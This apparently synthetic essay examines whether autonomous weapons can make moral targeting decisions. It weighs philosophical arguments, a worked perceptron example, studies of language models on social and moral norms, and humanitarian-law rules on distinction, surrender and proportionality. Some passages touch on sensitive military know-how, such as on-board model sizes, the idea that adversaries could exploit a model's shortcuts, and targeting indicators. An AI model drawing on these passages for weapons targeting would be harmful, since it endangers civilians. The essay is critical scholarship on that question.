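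The example is less helpful than it looks because the interviewer does the difficult part. Law has a similar problem when used as a moral code, because it is full of words like "reasonable" and judges have to decide what they mean in particular cases. MacIntosh says that understanding the law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law always specifies when. This is very close to what Groff and Symons say about the teenager. MacIntosh's point about the division of labour is much better, because it depends only on whether somebody can codify the judgement that a particular job requires.

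### How certain the premises are

John Danaher, a philosopher of law, wrote on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that the case against codifiability was somewhat plausible but not conclusive. The argument needs two claims that are hard to establish: that moral judgement can't be codified, and that no machine could exercise judgement that can't be codified. Danaher thought the second was especially risky, since people who claim that AI can't do something in principle have often been proved wrong. He suggested that machine learning and the emulation of a human brain might avoid the need to state any moral principles.

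Purves and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their premises might be false. They replied that their claims, if true, "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality", so the objection doesn't depend on the current state of technology. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the claims are true. An unproved conjecture in arithmetic is also necessarily true if it is true at all, but it would still be unsafe to rely on it when designing a bridge.

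Suppose somebody is 70% confident in each premise and the two are independent. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so this person could find both premises fairly convincing and still think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false. That level of confidence may justify caution about a new weapon, but it is too low to support a confident claim that no machine will ever be able to make these decisions, which is what an objection "in principle" was supposed to establish.

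### Doing without moral judgement

Even if both premises are true, they imply only that an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement, not that it will attack the wrong people.

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the idea that a machine's targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it. She replies to the argument from uncodifiability that a conscientious commander can supply the moral judgement by using the weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. The machine then needs only one reliable test for a limited setting, rather than knowledge of everything that could make a killing right or wrong. Arandjelović's only objection to this reply is that it is too modest.

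Moral judgement could plausibly be written as rules for a weapon that defends an aircraft carrier. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, describes one that shoots down large, fast objects close to the ship if they don't answer a query with a civilian signal. An airliner with a broken transponder could still be in danger, so somebody has to judge whether airliners are likely to be there, but they can do this in advance. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* points out that a single lawful design would refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law of war.

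Burri's condition also rules out some weapons. If the investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, it could recognise a propane tank, and somebody sent it to a petrol station in a city. Recognising a propane tank is far from enough to make killing permissible in a place where civilians buy petrol. On Burri's view, whoever sent the drone is at fault, and the human judgement that the objection is meant to protect is still necessary, although it comes before the attack.

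Danaher used a numerical example to make a similar point. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, and so selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine can't use moral reasons, but it is fast and good at finding the right targets, and selects an inappropriate one 5% of the time. Over 1,000 selections, insisting on the soldier means accepting 150 more wrongful attacks for the sake of judgement that, in this example, doesn't prevent them.

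Danaher invented the percentages, and the argument depends heavily on them. An error rate describes only the kinds of situation in which it was measured. The soldiers' 200 mistakes might be spread across many people and places, while the machine's 50 might all involve wedding convoys, which every copy of the program would attack in the same way. If the war moved to a region with more weddings, the machine's 5% error rate would rise. The comparison also treats all wrongful attacks as equally bad, when some are worse than others.

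If some moral considerations can't be written as rules, a machine that runs on rules should miss them and so make more errors. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will build the 5% machine for open-ended fighting, but not a reason to reject one that has been built and properly tested. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets the standard at doing better than the average human soldier, which is lower than moral perfection and can be measured, though with difficulty.

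### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their second argument grants that a machine might choose its targets as well as a person or better. They argued that something would still be wrong with its killings, because whoever decides matters of life and death has to act for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent needs something like a belief or a desire, or has to take some fact as counting in favour of the act. On their view, a machine has no such states and cannot take facts as reasons. This argument would apply even to a machine that never made a terrible mistake, whereas the human factor objection was about avoiding such mistakes.

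They supported it with two imaginary soldiers. The first is a sociopath who doesn't enjoy hurting people but doesn't see harm to them as a reason to hold back. His country is fighting a just war against an invader, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys every rule about sparing civilians and limiting force, without recognising that his enemies' suffering is bad.

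The second is a racist who goes to the same sort of war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to see its members die. He too kills only people he is permitted to kill. Most of us would be uncomfortable about sending either man. Purves and colleagues concluded that we should also be uncomfortable about autonomous weapons, which resemble the sociopath because they act for neither good reasons nor bad ones. They admitted that some sociopaths already get into armies, but thought a policy of deploying them in large numbers would be much worse.

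The discomfort may not be about reasons. Burri suggests that the problem with the sociopath is that only his superiors' good orders keep him in line. He would massacre a village if they told him to, whereas the machine in the argument is supposed to get every decision right by itself. This is a fair reply about an ideal machine, but a real one might be closer to the sociopath in this respect, since somebody who can change its software may be able to change whom it kills. That worry is about bad outcomes, though, and better security could reduce it.

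Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, questions whether each soldier must fight with the right intention. Just war theory, the traditional account of when and how it is right to fight, requires a right intention of the leaders who take a country to war. Dombrovszki says Purves and colleagues went beyond the traditional theory when they extended this requirement to each soldier's conduct in battle. Because armies work through a chain of command, he thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. The similarity to the sociopath doesn't trouble him either, since armies want machines that follow directions without a moral sense of their own.

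Purves and colleagues' remarks about landmines suggest how they would answer. A mine has no reasons for killing anyone, but unlike an autonomous weapon, it doesn't choose whom to kill. They accepted the odd consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They added that such a mine would be a moral improvement in another way, because it would spare civilians. A civilian crossing the minefield would almost certainly think that this improvement far outweighs the objection.

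Driverless cars are also a problem for the argument, since they sometimes have to "decide" whom to hit and don't act for moral reasons either. Purves and colleagues replied that cars have a peaceful purpose and seldom face such choices, whereas killing is part of a weapon's normal function. Dombrovszki objects that combatants are legitimate targets in war, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of other people, which makes the difference much smaller. In the end Purves and colleagues accepted that driverless cars might fail their test as well, which is consistent but makes the test look rather demanding.

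Soldiers may not always act for the right reasons either. Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. In Young's view, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the machine because of their reasons, and even they might not be if using machines saved lives. If Young is right, the racist soldier is an awkward example for Purves and colleagues, because human armies will include racist soldiers.

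Arandjelović goes further and argues that machines can have reasons. If a reason is just stored knowledge that moves an agent to act, it shouldn't matter whether neurons or a computer store it. But a thermostat stores a temperature and acts on it, and few people would say that it turns on the heating for a reason. The definition therefore needs a further condition.

Purves and colleagues called the lack of right reasons a strong reason against using autonomous weapons for life-or-death decisions, but said other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. MacIntosh similarly argues that any supposed inherent wrong in being killed by a machine could be outweighed, just as you should grab a hot doorknob to get out of a burning building even though it is bad to burn your hand.

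Danaher's figures indicate roughly how strong the reason would have to be. Suppose a wrongful attack has a badness of 1, and lacking a right reason for an attack has a badness of *c*. Over 1,000 attacks the machine's total is 50 + 1,000*c*, because 50 of its attacks are wrongful and all of them lack a right reason, including the 950 on legitimate targets. A soldier who always acts for the right reasons but makes 200 wrongful attacks has a total of 200. The totals are equal when *c* is 0.15, so the soldier is the better choice only if killing a legitimate target without the right reason is more than 15% as bad as a wrongful attack. If the soldier acts for the right reasons only half the time, his total rises to 200 + 500*c*, and the threshold doubles to 30%.

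Ross would probably have distrusted this arithmetic, and Purves and colleagues might too, given their view of moral rules. But they still have to say whether the reason is strong enough to justify 150 more wrongful attacks. Civilians wrongly attacked would lose a great deal, and it is hard to see what an enemy soldier who is a legitimate target and will die either way gains from being shot by somebody with the right thoughts.

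## Whether a machine can learn what nobody has stated

Danaher suggests that machine learning might avoid the need to state any moral principles. This challenges premise 2, which holds that a machine can act only on what people have put into code. If "code" means rules that somebody has stated, a tiny program is enough to show that the premise is false. It is much harder to say how much of a soldier's unstated understanding a machine could learn in the same way, and tests published since 2025 have had mixed results.

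### A program that learns which remarks are rude

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described one of the first learning programs, the perceptron, in the 1950s. Suppose somebody wants a perceptron to pick out rude remarks. For each one, it receives a 1 or 0 for whether the remark is an insult and a 1 or 0 for whether the speaker and listener are friends, with 1 meaning yes. The people who provide the examples call a remark rude only if it is an insult between people who aren't friends.

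The program multiplies each input by a number called its weight, then adds the results to a further number called the bias:

sum = bias + (insult weight × insult) + (friends weight × friends)

The program answers "rude" if the sum is above 0. The bias and both weights start at 0. If the program misses a rude remark, it adds each input to that input's weight and adds 1 to the bias. If it wrongly calls a remark rude, it subtracts the same amounts. After a right answer, it changes nothing.

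The program goes through the remarks in a fixed order: an insult to a stranger (1,0), an insult to a friend (1,1), a polite remark to a stranger (0,0) and a polite remark to a friend (0,1). It makes six mistakes before it settles:

| Pass | Remark it gets wrong | Sum | Answer | New bias | New insult weight | New friends weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insult to a stranger | 0 | Not rude | 1 | 1 | 0 |
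| 1 | Insult to a friend | 2 | Rude | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Insult to a stranger | 0 | Not rude | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Insult to a friend | 1 | Rude | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | Insult to a stranger | 0 | Not rude | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | Polite remark to a stranger | 1 | Rude | 0 | 1 | −2 |

On the fourth pass the sums are 1, −1, 0 and −2, so the program gets all four remarks right and does not change again.

The final weights amount to the rule that insults are rude except between friends, but nobody typed that rule in. In an example this small, the people who gave the verdicts could have stated the rule, and anyone can read it off the weights. But the procedure would have run the same way on verdicts from people who found some remarks rude and couldn't say why. Polanyi's radiology students learned from examples in much the same way. In a network with billions of weights, usually nobody can read the rule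 off the weights.

Nobody had to state a criterion to produce the three numbers, so they are code only in the wide sense that suits premise 2, not in the narrow sense that suits premise 1.

Rosenblatt's procedure always finds suitable weights if there are any, but sometimes there aren't. Suppose people also find stiff politeness between friends rude. The bias *b*, insult weight *i* and friends weight *f* would then have to meet four conditions:

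- *b* + *i* > 0, because an insult to a stranger is rude
- *b* + *f* > 0, because stiff politeness to a friend is rude
- *b* ≤ 0, because politeness to a stranger isn't
- *b* + *i* + *f* ≤ 0, because an insult to a friend isn't

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2*b* + *i* + *f* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*b* + *i* + *f* ≤ 0, so no weights will work. Engineers solve this problem by arranging many similar units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Modern neural networks have this structure, although they use a different method to correct the weights.

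### What people still supply

People contributed a good deal to the perceptron's success. They chose its two inputs, so it could never have discovered that tone of voice matters. They supplied the verdicts, and the program would have learned any prejudice in them. They also decided what counted as a mistake and how much each kind mattered. The perceptron's training gave equal weight to a missed insult and a false accusation, which would be a strange assumption to build into a weapon.

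Larger networks need less of this help. A network that sorts photographs can start from the brightness of each pixel and develop its own features. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gets most of its training by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, so the right answers are already in the text. Engineers still choose the text and the goal, and usually adjust the model afterwards using people's ratings of its replies.

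*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early attempt to train a program in ethics. A medical ethicist trained the program, MedEthEx, on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She rated how strongly each possible response engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked which response was right overall. The program then worked out a procedure that reproduced her verdicts from her ratings. Ross had left the weighing of such duties to judgement, but MedEthEx found a formula for one person's judgement. However, the ethicist had to rate the duties herself, which is a large part of the judgement, and the program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

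In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) defends something close to premise 2, arguing that even a weapon that has learned from data is "ultimately bound by its programming". People shape everything it decides, Bellaby argues, although several layers of learned behaviour may separate them from the result. Bellaby's main concern, a reasonable one, is that people should not escape responsibility for what the weapon does. But the argument doesn't save the human factor objection, because it makes premise 2 true only by counting learned behaviour as code.

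### Everyday norms

A defender of the objection can accept all this and still reply that learning to judge rudeness from two inputs is far from having common sense. Language models are a good test of Collins's doubts about machines that take no part in social life, because these models have never been to a church or a job interview.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9. They then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the averages than any participant did. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers,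 like the participants' ratings, it still beat 99.6% of them. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat 96.0% to 98.7% of participants by the same measure.

The comparison favours the models because they were trying to predict an average, while the people were giving their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus loses accuracy by saying so. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is largely a person's estimate of a shared norm, which is partly true. Even if the ranking exaggerates the models' ability, GPT-4.5's average error was only 0.68 points on the ten-point scale. Some of the scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview, are also unlikely to come up often in writing, so the models can't have been relying only on memorised sentences.

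Collins could answer that the models depend on the writing of people who have taken part in society, and that they will become outdated as customs change. Both points seem right, but they give little support to premise 2. If a weapon needs to know how people behave at weddings, second-hand knowledge is enough, provided it is accurate and somebody keeps it up to date.

The models' mistakes are more of a problem. Three of the four rated reading in church much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they interpreted it as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. All four rated mumbling in a cinema too low, perhaps because it is rude in many settings, though it is the considerate way to talk during a film. When one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction, so an army couldn't rely on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

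Models do worse when researchers define common sense as sharing the majority's views and knowing what those views are. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would. A respondent's score was √(*c* × *a*), where *c* is the share of statements on which the respondent sided with the majority and *a* is the share on which the respondent correctly predicted the majority's view. The median person outscored 25 of the models. Most of the models are now old, so the ranking is largely out of date, but on questions like these there may be no correct answer for even a newer model to learn. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up agreed with it,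 and it is hard to see why the other nine lacked common sense.

### The norms of other societies

The participants in the etiquette study were all American, but a drone may fly over people with quite different customs. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

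All four models made societies look too similar, estimating differences that were on average less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their average correlations with the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in step with the survey and 0 would mean no relationship. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

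The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, the idea behind premise 1 is partly right. A learning program doesn't need anybody to state a custom, but the custom has to leave traces in the training data, and customs that everyone takes for granted may leave few. Engineers could look for traces in other data, such as video, but they would first have to collect it.

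When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. A weapon's designers would therefore have to specify the society it was operating in, and even then such a model would probably underestimate how much that society differed from others. The study doesn't show that a foreign drone operator would do better, since it didn't ask people to guess the norms of societies they had never lived in.

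### Moral judgement

Many researchers used to expect that a machine would acquire moral understanding only if somebody programmed a moral theory into it or found a special way for it to learn values. Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that training a model on huge amounts of text and then adjusting it with human feedback turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. The quality of that reasoning is still in dispute.

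Readers tend to like ethical advice from AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's answers to twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, with those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers who didn't know who had written which answer preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result could easily be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated advice from the later model GPT-4o above the columnist's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones would presumably do at least as well. But these studies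 measured how good the advice seemed to readers, and fluent prose can make weak advice seem better than it is.

A weapon would also never be given a written account of its problem, as a columnist is. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argued that ready-made dilemmas come with much of the moral analysis already done. In one of theirs, a doctor in a war-torn country has enough medicine for only one of two patients, a young child and an elderly person. Almost every detail in the description matters, so there is little to pick out. In their first experiment, with 12 cases like this, 590 people compared answers from six models and from members of the public, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of five measures. For a second experiment, they wrote 12 new cases with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. Three of the six models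 were then significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered.

The reversal seems fairly small from the figures, although Kilov and colleagues call it striking. They measured each model's skill as a number β, with the public at 0, so that the chance of an assessor preferring the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The best model at identifying what mattered in the first experiment had a β of 0.33, which gives a 58% chance. The worst in the second had a β of −0.35, which gives 41%. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each case, so the models faced stronger answers than an average person would have given.

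Largely the same team got a more optimistic result with newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then do so again after adding distractions such as unrelated stories and irrelevant details. They used software to score how similar the two lists were in meaning, and the average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A model that gave the same vague list every time would score perfectly, so the result shows consistency rather than correctness. Kilov and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about moral competence in practice from how well a model analyses written cases.

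Zhu and Lazar come closer to testing correctness. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models analysed the dilemmas in their own way, they scored between 68% and 72% against the checklists. When the models were asked to write checklists themselves, they captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. This is good evidence that the models can identify which considerations bear on a case. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, also captured 81.2%, although it scored only 54.4% when it wrote an ordinary analysis. Listing relevant points seems much easier than combining them into the sound judgement that a decision to attack requires.

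Other results suggest that models weigh considerations differently from people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly or turned the hostages into the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models, whereas family had the largest effect on the 132 people in a small survey. A drone operator shouldn't favour relatives, so it isn't obvious that models should copy the human pattern.

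High agreement on average can also hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older models' ratings of 60 situations correlated strongly with those of 940 people but differed clearly on 52 of the situations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models match people's judgements where people mostly agree, but fail to capture the range of opinion where they don't. If that is still true, a model may judge reliably that bombing a wedding is wrong but be overconfident about how many civilian deaths a military target could justify.

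### Resembling a ban

Some critics think it would not be enough for a weapon to learn to give the right answers in all of these tests. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy, considers a machine that has learned from examples of lawful conduct in war but contains no explicit statement of the law. Schieman argues that such a machine would not learn that it is always illegal to target civilians intentionally. At best it would learn "something closely resembling that law", perhaps that targeting civilians is wrong other things being equal, which is morally a very different rule.

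The perceptron can illustrate this. Suppose its first input now records whether killing a person would bring a military advantage, and its second records whether the person is a civilian. The trainers approve an attack only if there is an advantage and the person isn't a civilian. These are the same four cases as before, so the program ends up with the same numbers: 1 for advantage, −2 for civilian and a bias of 0. But suppose developers later let the first input grade the advantage from 0 to 5, and the weapon finds a civilian engineer whose death would score 3. The sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so it attacks. The trainers intended a ban on attacking civilians, but the program learned a penalty that a large enough advantage can outweigh.

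A programmer can fix this because the ban on attacking civilians is easy to state. It can be a separate rule that blocks the attack whenever the civilian input is 1, regardless of the sum. The machine then needs to learn only who is a civilian, which is still hard, partly because civilians lose their protection while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It will sometimes get this wrong, but so will a soldier who accepts the ban completely. Schieman's argument is therefore strong against a weapon that learns everything from examples, but weaker against one that combines learned recognition with written prohibitions.

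Schieman also argues that complying with a rule is different from following it. Somebody who types with shoes on complies with a possible rule that typists must wear shoes, but doesn't follow it, because the rule plays no part in explaining what they do. As an objection to a machine's reasons, this resembles Purves and colleagues' argument about acting for the right reasons. The distinction matters to somebody worried about terrible mistakes because accidental compliance may stop when circumstances change. Schieman adds that nobody can inspect a large network well enough to be sure which rule it has learned.

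Examples also leave some doubt about whether a person has learned a rule, as with the pupil adding 2 in McDowell's article. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong, and much less of how machines do. Asking a language model to explain its rule may not help, because a good explanation could also be an imitation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem in evaluating moral competence, since a model may be reasoning about a case or only reproducing patterns from its training. The difference matters most in cases unlike the training examples.

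### Conditions that differ from training

Schieman thinks networks are good at cases that fall between their training examples and poor at cases beyond them. This now looks too pessimistic about the largest models, given how well they handled odd combinations of behaviour and setting in the etiquette study. But they can still go wrong when a familiar-looking question has an unusual answer. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight leading models on 100 brainteasers that it describes as trivially easy for people, and the best model got 80.3% right. It attributes the failures to shortcuts that work in most contexts and fail in a few. In war, an enemy who knows the shortcuts has a strong incentive to create situations in which they fail.

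Vision models, which are closer to what a weapon needs, have had more serious trouble. *EgoNormia* (2025) tested models on what it would be appropriate to do next in first-person videos. They did worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which norms applied and which took priority. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, reports that general-purpose models perform much worse on first-person video than on ordinary video. For example, LaViLa, an earlier model trained on millions of clips of people handling things, picked the right noun for a clip 74% of the time but the right verb only 47% of the time.

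The gap between nouns and verbs is worrying when a machine has to judge what people are doing, because burying a bomb and repairing a drain may both involve a man, a shovel and a road. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a drone films from above and at a distance, so its footage differs from both kinds. Engineers would need examples filmed from that position, including enough of the rare, innocent activities that look suspicious from the air.

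### What the weapons carry

Armies publish little about the models inside their weapons, but the available evidence suggests they are much simpler than the programs in most of these tests. Bellaby describes older systems, such as a South Korean sentry gun and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, as reacting to a simple trigger, for example somebody crossing a line. Premise 2 is nearly true of such a weapon, since its designers could state the trigger in a sentence.

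The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently more advanced, because it had learned from examples what its targets looked like. But it had no antenna, so it couldn't use a large model in a data centre and was limited to what could run on its cheap minicomputer.

This is restrictive, because a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 144 gigabytes, while the small computers Nvidia has sold for around $250 have 8 gigabytes of memory. A language model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes, so it might just fit, and engineers can shrink it further by storing the weights less precisely. Recognising propane tanks requires only a program that picks out objects in pictures, which can work with a few million weights.

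A small language model may well end up in a weapon, since LLaMA 3.2 3B is about the right size, but its scores on general tests would be a poor guide to how it would behave there. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights four standard tests of common sense, then eight tasks that ought to draw on it. The test scores helped to predict which models would keep track of people's false beliefs and notice physically impossible stories, but were little use for predicting which would recognise emotions or sarcasm. To find out whether a model could recognise a wedding, an army would have to test it on footage of weddings in the region where it was going to fight, filmed from the height at which the drone flies.

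## Which targeting decisions need judgement

Premise 3 is that good decisions to kill need implicit understanding. One way to test it is to go through what international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires of an attacker. The law sets only a minimum, and it allows some attacks that some people would think wrong, such as bombing enemy soldiers in their beds. But if a lawful decision is good enough, premise 3 is false of any decision that depends only on rules a machine could obey just by recognising what is in front of it.

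In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, argues that the law requires human understanding much less often than critics of autonomous weapons assume. By his standard, an army may use a machine that would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. The *Harvard National Security Journal* published the article and, in 2025, two replies and Heller's answer to them.

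### Distinction

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. It appears in Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attack.

In a war between regular armies, distinction depends mainly on visible features. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets wherever they are and whatever they intend, unless they are out of the fight. Heller concludes that a machine only has to recognise a uniform, or the fixed sign that members of a militia wear. As evidence that machines can do this, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy.

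In their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorist Schwarz and the ethicist of war Renic object that this figure comes from the company's own material. They add that Heller's similar figure for recognising weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for hidden guns in places like shopping malls. They are right that neither figure is much of a guide to how well a machine would spot a muddy uniform through smoke. But their objection is about how well machines recognise uniforms, and it doesn't show that recognising one takes judgement.

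But many fighters don't wear uniforms. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, says that distinction takes judgement based on awareness of the situation, as well as good observation and recognition. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) made a related point in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for UN talks. She argued that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, since the 1977 Protocol essentially defines civilians as people who aren't combatants.

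The lack of a definition matters little when the enemy wears uniforms, because a machine can attack people in uniforms it recognises and leave everybody else alone. When the enemy dresses like the rest of the population, the machine has to go by what people do instead of how they look.

### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its influential guidance on this rule, the Red Cross defines direct participation as specific hostile acts designed to support one side in the conflict, such as firing at the enemy, marking targets for others or delivering ammunition to soldiers on the front line.

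Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey argue that a machine can't apply this rule because it can't understand people's intentions. Heller replies that the rule is mostly not about intentions. According to the Red Cross, the rule depends on the objective purpose of the act, not on the state of mind of each person involved. A driver who takes ammunition to the front is a lawful target even if he hates the war and only does it for the money.

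This seems right as an account of the law, but a fact can be objective without being visible. A crate of ammunition and a crate of tinned fish may look identical from the air. To work out which one a driver is carrying, a soldier might consider where the driver came from, who is waiting for him and whether he is avoiding the main road. This often means guessing the driver's intention, which is some of the best evidence about whether he meets the legal test, even though it isn't part of the test.

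Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports that some targeting systems that use AI treat regularly changing one's phone number as a sign of being a combatant when it occurs alongside other indicators. The phone records are objective, but they can be weak evidence because many civilians in a war zone also have reasons to change their number.

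### Surrender

The Protocol also prohibits attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British organisation Article 36, which works on weapons, lists them as people in the enemy's power, people defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck, and people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

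In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) argued that the signs of surrender vary between countries and between types of military unit, so recognising surrender basically means recognising an intention. Heller disagrees, because the rule protects people who *express* the intention, whether or not they have it. A soldier who secretly wants to surrender but keeps running with his rifle is still a lawful target, while one who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol describes the usual signs. On land, soldiers put down their weapons and raise their hands, or come out of shelter under a white flag. Aircrew waggle their aircraft's wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. A ship ceases fire and lowers its flag. Heller thinks recognising these signs is an object-recognition task, much like recognising a uniform.

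He is probably right about the usual signs, but the rule covers more than those. The commentary introduces the signs on land with the words "in general", and a soldier with a broken arm may have to surrender in some other way. The Protocol also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. A man lying still behind a wall could be unconscious or taking aim, and a soldier would have to judge which from what had just happened.

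False surrender supports the critics less than one might expect. Sparrow says that a machine would have to tell real surrenders from feigned ones, which is harder than recognising the signal. Heller answers that people can't do this reliably either, since fighters would have stopped faking surrender long ago if it didn't work. Often the best clue that a surrender is false is that the person reaches for the weapon he has just put down. A machine can watch for that, and it can wait longer than a soldier because it has no life to lose.

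### The children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch invented a case in 2012 that combines several of these problems. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation thought a soldier could identify with the mother's fear and see that the children were playing, whereas an autonomous weapon might register only somebody running towards it and two armed people.

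Heller's response depends on what the guns look like and what the mother shouts:

- If the guns are recognisable as toys, the question is only whether the attacker recognises them. Pointing a toy at a soldier isn't taking part in hostilities. Heller quotes the lawyer Marco Sassóli, who says that the soldier couldn't lawfully fire even if the children hated him and wanted him dead.
- If the guns look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the attacker has to understand her words. A machine may know her language when the soldier doesn't.
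- If the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear, Heller accepts that a soldier would do better. The soldier is more likely to realise that the children are playing, and that their mother is afraid of a terrible misunderstanding.

So even Heller agrees that some lawful decisions require an understanding of other people. This supports premise 3 for those decisions, but it doesn't show that only humans could ever have that understanding. In 2023, Heller thought machines with common sense were decades away, if possible at all. Language models have since become good at predicting everyday norms, although vision models have had trouble working out what people in videos are doing.

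A machine might also spare the children without understanding play. An army could program it never to fire at children, or to hold fire until somebody shot first. The law doesn't require this much restraint, since a child who is really fighting can be a lawful target. The restraint would also sometimes keep the machine from protecting soldiers beside it, but if no soldiers are nearby, the army loses little by risking the machine.

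### Proportionality

An attacker who has correctly identified a military target must still consider the civilians around it. Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must therefore estimate both the harm and the military advantage, and judge whether the harm is excessive.

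Armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and Heller thinks a programmer could build them into a weapon. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the campaign. A bridge that is vital on Monday may be useless by Thursday because the plan has changed, and the weapon may not have been updated.

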